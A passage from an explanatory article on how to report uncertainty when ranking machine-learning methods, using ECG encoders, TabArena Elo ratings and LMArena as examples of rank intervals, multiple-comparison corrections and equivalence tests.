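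Valid rank intervals can come from the differences instead. The researchers compute an interval for every pair of methods and make the intervals wide enough that, in 95% of repeated studies, all of them contain the true differences at once. Statisticians call these simultaneous intervals. With K methods, each method's range of ranks is then

best possible rank = 1 + number of methods that are clearly better

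worst possible rank = K − number of methods that are clearly worse

Here "clearly" means that the interval for the difference excludes zero. If all the intervals for the differences contain the true values, every method that looks clearly better really is better, so every rank interval contains the true rank.

For the three ECG methods, a simple way to get simultaneous intervals is the Bonferroni correction, which replaces the usual 1.96 standard errors with 2.39:

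| Pair | Difference | Ordinary 95% interval | Simultaneous 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| KED − MERL | 0.015 | 0.001 to 0.029 | −0.002 to 0.032 |
| KED − D-BETA | 0.021 | 0.006 to 0.036 | 0.003 to 0.039 |
| MERL − D-BETA | 0.006 | −0.011 to 0.023 | −0.014 to 0.026 |

Only KED's lead over D-BETA remains significant after the correction. KED's rank interval is 1 to 2, MERL's is 1 to 3 and D-BETA's is 2 to 3. The order of the scores hasn't changed, but the data don't establish that KED is first.

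If the assumed correlation were 0.6 instead of 0.4, KED's lead over MERL would survive the correction and KED would be first alone. Anyone with the methods' predictions could compute the actual correlation, but a reader can't get it from published scores and intervals.

The example also shows a weakness of tiers, the groups of tied methods that some leaderboards use. MERL is not clearly different from either KED or D-BETA, but KED and D-BETA are clearly different from each other. Any tier that contains MERL must either leave out a method tied with MERL or include two methods that differ. Rank intervals avoid this problem because they can overlap.

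### Correcting for many comparisons

Without a correction, the chance of a false difference rises quickly with the number of methods. These figures are for methods that are all equally good, with equal standard errors and equal correlations between scores:

| Methods | Pairs | Chance of at least one false difference | Standard errors needed, Bonferroni | Standard errors needed, joint method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
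| 3 | 3 | 12% | 2.39 | 2.34 |
| 6 | 15 | 37% | 2.94 | 2.85 |
| 10 | 45 | 63% | 3.26 | 3.16 |

The joint method uses the overlap between the differences. If KED's score was high by chance, its leads over MERL and D-BETA are both too large. In each bootstrap resample, the researchers calculate how far every difference has moved from its observed value, in standard errors, and keep only the largest movement. The 95th percentile of those largest movements replaces 1.96. This usually gives slightly narrower intervals than Bonferroni.

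A team can reduce the number of comparisons by deciding in advance to compare only its own method with the others. With ten methods, that means nine comparisons instead of 45. Comparing the others with whichever method came first still counts as 45 comparisons, because the scores determined the choice. For example, the gap between first and last place is always the largest of the 45.

The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure suits a long list of findings, such as the labels on which one encoder beats another. It allows some of those findings to be false, so it doesn't give valid rank intervals for a whole leaderboard.

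### TabArena and LMArena

Some public leaderboards already show uncertainty. TabArena, a benchmark for machine learning on tables of data, uses Elo ratings, a system best known from chess. evaluma's *Ranking Models by Head-to-Head Dominance*, a tutorial for a software package, explains a version adapted from TabArena. Every pair of models plays one match on each dataset, and the higher score wins. The ratings R are those that best fit the results under the formula

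P(model i beats model j) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−(Rᵢ − Rⱼ)/400))

A gap of 400 points therefore means odds of ten to one. The tutorial has an invented example with seven datasets:

| Model | Mean score | Elo rating | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.633 | 842 | 266 to 977 |
| B | 0.539 | 1,312 | 1,151 to 2,771 |
| C | 0.457 | 1,037 | 601 to 1,170 |
| D | 0.381 | 808 | 260 to 923 |

Model A has the best average because it scores about 0.97 on two datasets where the others score below 0.1. On the other five datasets it scores lower than every other model, including D, which has the worst average. A user who needs a model for tasks like those five should prefer B. The mean can obscure such frequent losses. Elo counts them, but it treats a win by 0.02 the same as a win by 0.9, so it can obscure a large advantage.

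The tutorial's intervals also measure less than its text implies. It attributes the wide interval for B to resamples that draw mostly from the two datasets where B does badly. But the procedure it describes resamples matches within each dataset, so each dataset keeps the same weight in every resample. The matches within a dataset aren't independent either, since six of them come from only four scores. When the tutorial adds three seeds per dataset, B's interval shrinks to between 1,217 and 1,475, although the benchmark still has only seven datasets. Estimating whether B would lead on new datasets requires resampling whole datasets.

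The tutorial then applies the method to 14 pre-trained image encoders on 19 geospatial datasets. It compares the Elo ranking with one based on a trimmed average, which leaves out the extreme scores. The same four encoders lead both rankings, but in a different order. The next eight have the same positions in both, and the last two swap places. The tutorial attributes the new order at the top to "genuine head-to-head consistency" and not to noise. That is doubtful, because first and fourth place are only 31 Elo points apart. By the Elo formula, the leader would win about 54% of their matches, or roughly ten of the 19 datasets.

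LMArena, a leaderboard for chatbots, collects votes from people who compare two anonymous answers to the same question. In 2024 it ranked each model as one plus the number of models whose confidence intervals lay entirely above its own, so models with similar ratings could share a rank. This resembles the formula for the best possible rank, but a reader who sees only that number can't tell how low the model might really rank. Voters may also prefer a confident or well-formatted answer to a more accurate one.

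In 2025 critics objected that some companies had tested several private versions of a model on LMArena and published only the best result. An interval around the published rating doesn't correct for that selection, so it is too optimistic, like an interval around the best of twelve EEG layers.

### When two methods count as equivalent

A paper that claims a method is as good as the leader but uses less compute needs an equivalence margin, the largest difference that would not matter in use. The usual procedure is two one-sided tests, one for each end of the margin. The methods count as equivalent at the 5% level if the 90% confidence interval for their difference lies entirely inside the margin. The interval is 90% rather than 95% because each test leaves out 5% at one end.

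PTB-XL Sub is probably too small to show that KED and MERL are equivalent within a margin of 0.01. Under the same assumed correlation of 0.4, the difference between their scores has a standard error of 0.0069, so its 90% interval extends 0.011 either side and wouldn't fit within the margin even if the scores were identical. For an 80% chance of showing equivalence when the methods are equal, the standard error would have to be about 0.0034, which needs roughly four times as many test patients.

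The appropriate margin depends on the use. For left bundle branch block, even a gap of 0.015 in AUROC made a large practical difference. Authors should therefore justify the margin and fix it before they see the test scores. Otherwise they could choose one just wide enough to contain their interval.

evaluma has a setting that counts small differences as draws. In the invented example, a threshold of 0.05 turns 10 of the 42 matches into draws and lowers B's rating from 1,312 to 1,224. This stops trivial differences from deciding matches, but it isn't a test of equivalence, because it compares the observed scores with the threshold and ignores their uncertainty.

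### A minimum report

A paper that claims first place for a pre-training method should report at least the following:

| What to report | Failure it would catch |
|---|---|
| The unit of resampling, such as patients or recordings | Intervals that are far too narrow, as when one person has many chest X-rays |
| Positive test cases per label, and the cut-off for excluding labels | A lead that comes almost entirely from 14 rare labels, as on CSN |
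| Scores for each label | Diagnoses in the wrong order in a data file |
| Paired differences with simultaneous intervals | A lead of 0.01 on a test set too small to support it |
| The number of runs, and what changed between them | Error bars from probe seeds presented as evidence about pre-training |
| The rule for choosing layers, settings and checkpoints, and the data it used | An EEG layer chosen on the test set |
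| An untrained copy of the encoder and well-tuned simple methods | A gain that comes from the network's design and not from pre-training |
| Every method's prediction for every test case | Guesses about how often two methods make the same mistakes |

The predictions are the most useful item because other researchers can use them to compute many of the others. The file needs only a coded patient number, the true labels and each method's scores. The paper also has to state how the team chose the layer and how many runs it discarded, since the file doesn't include that information.

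With a single pre-training run, the authors can say that their encoder scored higher, but not that the method reliably produces better encoders.

### How to word the result

The sentences below show how to word each of the three possible conclusions. The first two use the corrected intervals from the ECG example, and the third uses invented numbers.

- **Better:** "KED's encoder scored 0.021 higher than D-BETA's in macro-AUROC (simultaneous 95% interval 0.003 to 0.039). Each method had one pre-training run."
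- **Not distinguishable:** "KED's encoder scored 0.015 higher than MERL's, but the interval runs from −0.002 to 0.032, so the data don't show which is better."
- **Equivalent within a stated margin:** "Before testing, we set a margin of 0.01. The 90% interval for the difference runs from −0.004 to 0.006, so the two encoders are equivalent within that margin."

The second sentence gives both ends of the interval, so a reader can see that KED may have a large lead.

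### Cost and missing predictions

Limited compute can justify not repeating a long pre-training run, but it doesn't justify leaving out the bootstrap. On a 2021 laptop, André and colleagues needed 23 seconds to bootstrap the AUROC of 1,000 cases with 9,999 resamples, about a minute for 10,000 cases, and 2.4 hours for a million. A benchmark with many labels takes longer, but still very little time compared with the weeks it took to pre-train even a compact ECG encoder. When authors answer no to the NeurIPS question because of limited compute, reviewers could reasonably ask which source of variation would have taken too much compute to measure.

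Authors often lack their rivals' predictions. If the rival encoder is public, they can run it themselves, as Berger and colleagues did. If only its scores and intervals are public, they can calculate a worst case by adding the two standard errors. The worst-case 95% interval for the difference between KED and D-BETA on PTB-XL Sub is 0.021 ± 0.026, which includes zero. With the assumed correlation, the ordinary paired interval excludes zero. Without predictions, a lead that would otherwise be clear can look inconclusive, so authors who expect to win have a reason to publish their own predictions.

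### False precision and the search for significance

An interval can also make a result look more certain than it is. KED's range of 0.909 to 0.929 accounts only for the choice of test cases, not for variation between pre-training runs, errors in the labels or differences in patients between hospitals. To address the last of these, the FDA draft suggests testing a device at three or more clinical sites in different parts of the United States, generally not the ones that supplied the development data. A paper can list the sources of error that its interval leaves out, even if it can't quantify them all.

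Recht objects to the growth of the NeurIPS rules, which he calls "statistics creep". He thinks the 2021 question about error bars is reasonable, particularly for checking whether results are stable across runs, but he sees the later additions as statisticians trying to restrain a more successful way of doing research. Image-recognition rankings based on simple comparisons of test scores have largely held up, which supports his point about success. But those models often differed by much more than the 0.002 that separates first and second place on PTB-XL Form.

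Reporting more statistics could also lead authors to search for a significant result. If two equally good methods are compared on ten independent benchmarks, the chance of at least one significant difference at the 5% level is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. Choosing among several metrics, label sets and tests raises that chance further. Authors can prevent most of this by naming one main benchmark, metric and comparison before they use the test set, and by reporting all other results, significant or not. Fixed rules for a whole benchmark would work better still, because no individual team could change them.

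### Choosing a model when the evidence is weak

A hospital or company has to pick an encoder even if no lead is significant. It can choose on weaker evidence than a paper needs to claim first place, because picking the worse of two similar encoders does little harm. If the encoders are equally cheap and convenient, it should take the one with the higher score.

The expected loss from that choice is easy to estimate. With a flat prior, as in the medical-imaging survey, it is

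expected loss = SE × [φ(z) − z × (1 − Φ(z))]

Here SE is the standard error of the difference, z is the lead divided by SE, φ is the height of the standard normal curve at z, and Φ is the area below z. MERL leads D-BETA by 0.006 on PTB-XL Sub, with a standard error of about 0.0084 under the assumed correlation. D-BETA's encoder has a 24% chance of being truly better, but on average, choosing MERL's loses only about 0.001 in macro-AUROC. D-BETA's encoder could easily be worth choosing instead if it were much faster or easier to install.

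The hospital should also compare the models on the labels it cares about. D-BETA is far better than MERL at finding atrial premature beats and clearly worse at finding left ventricular hypertrophy. For a hospital that screens for either condition, that difference matters far more than the 0.006 gap between the models' averages.
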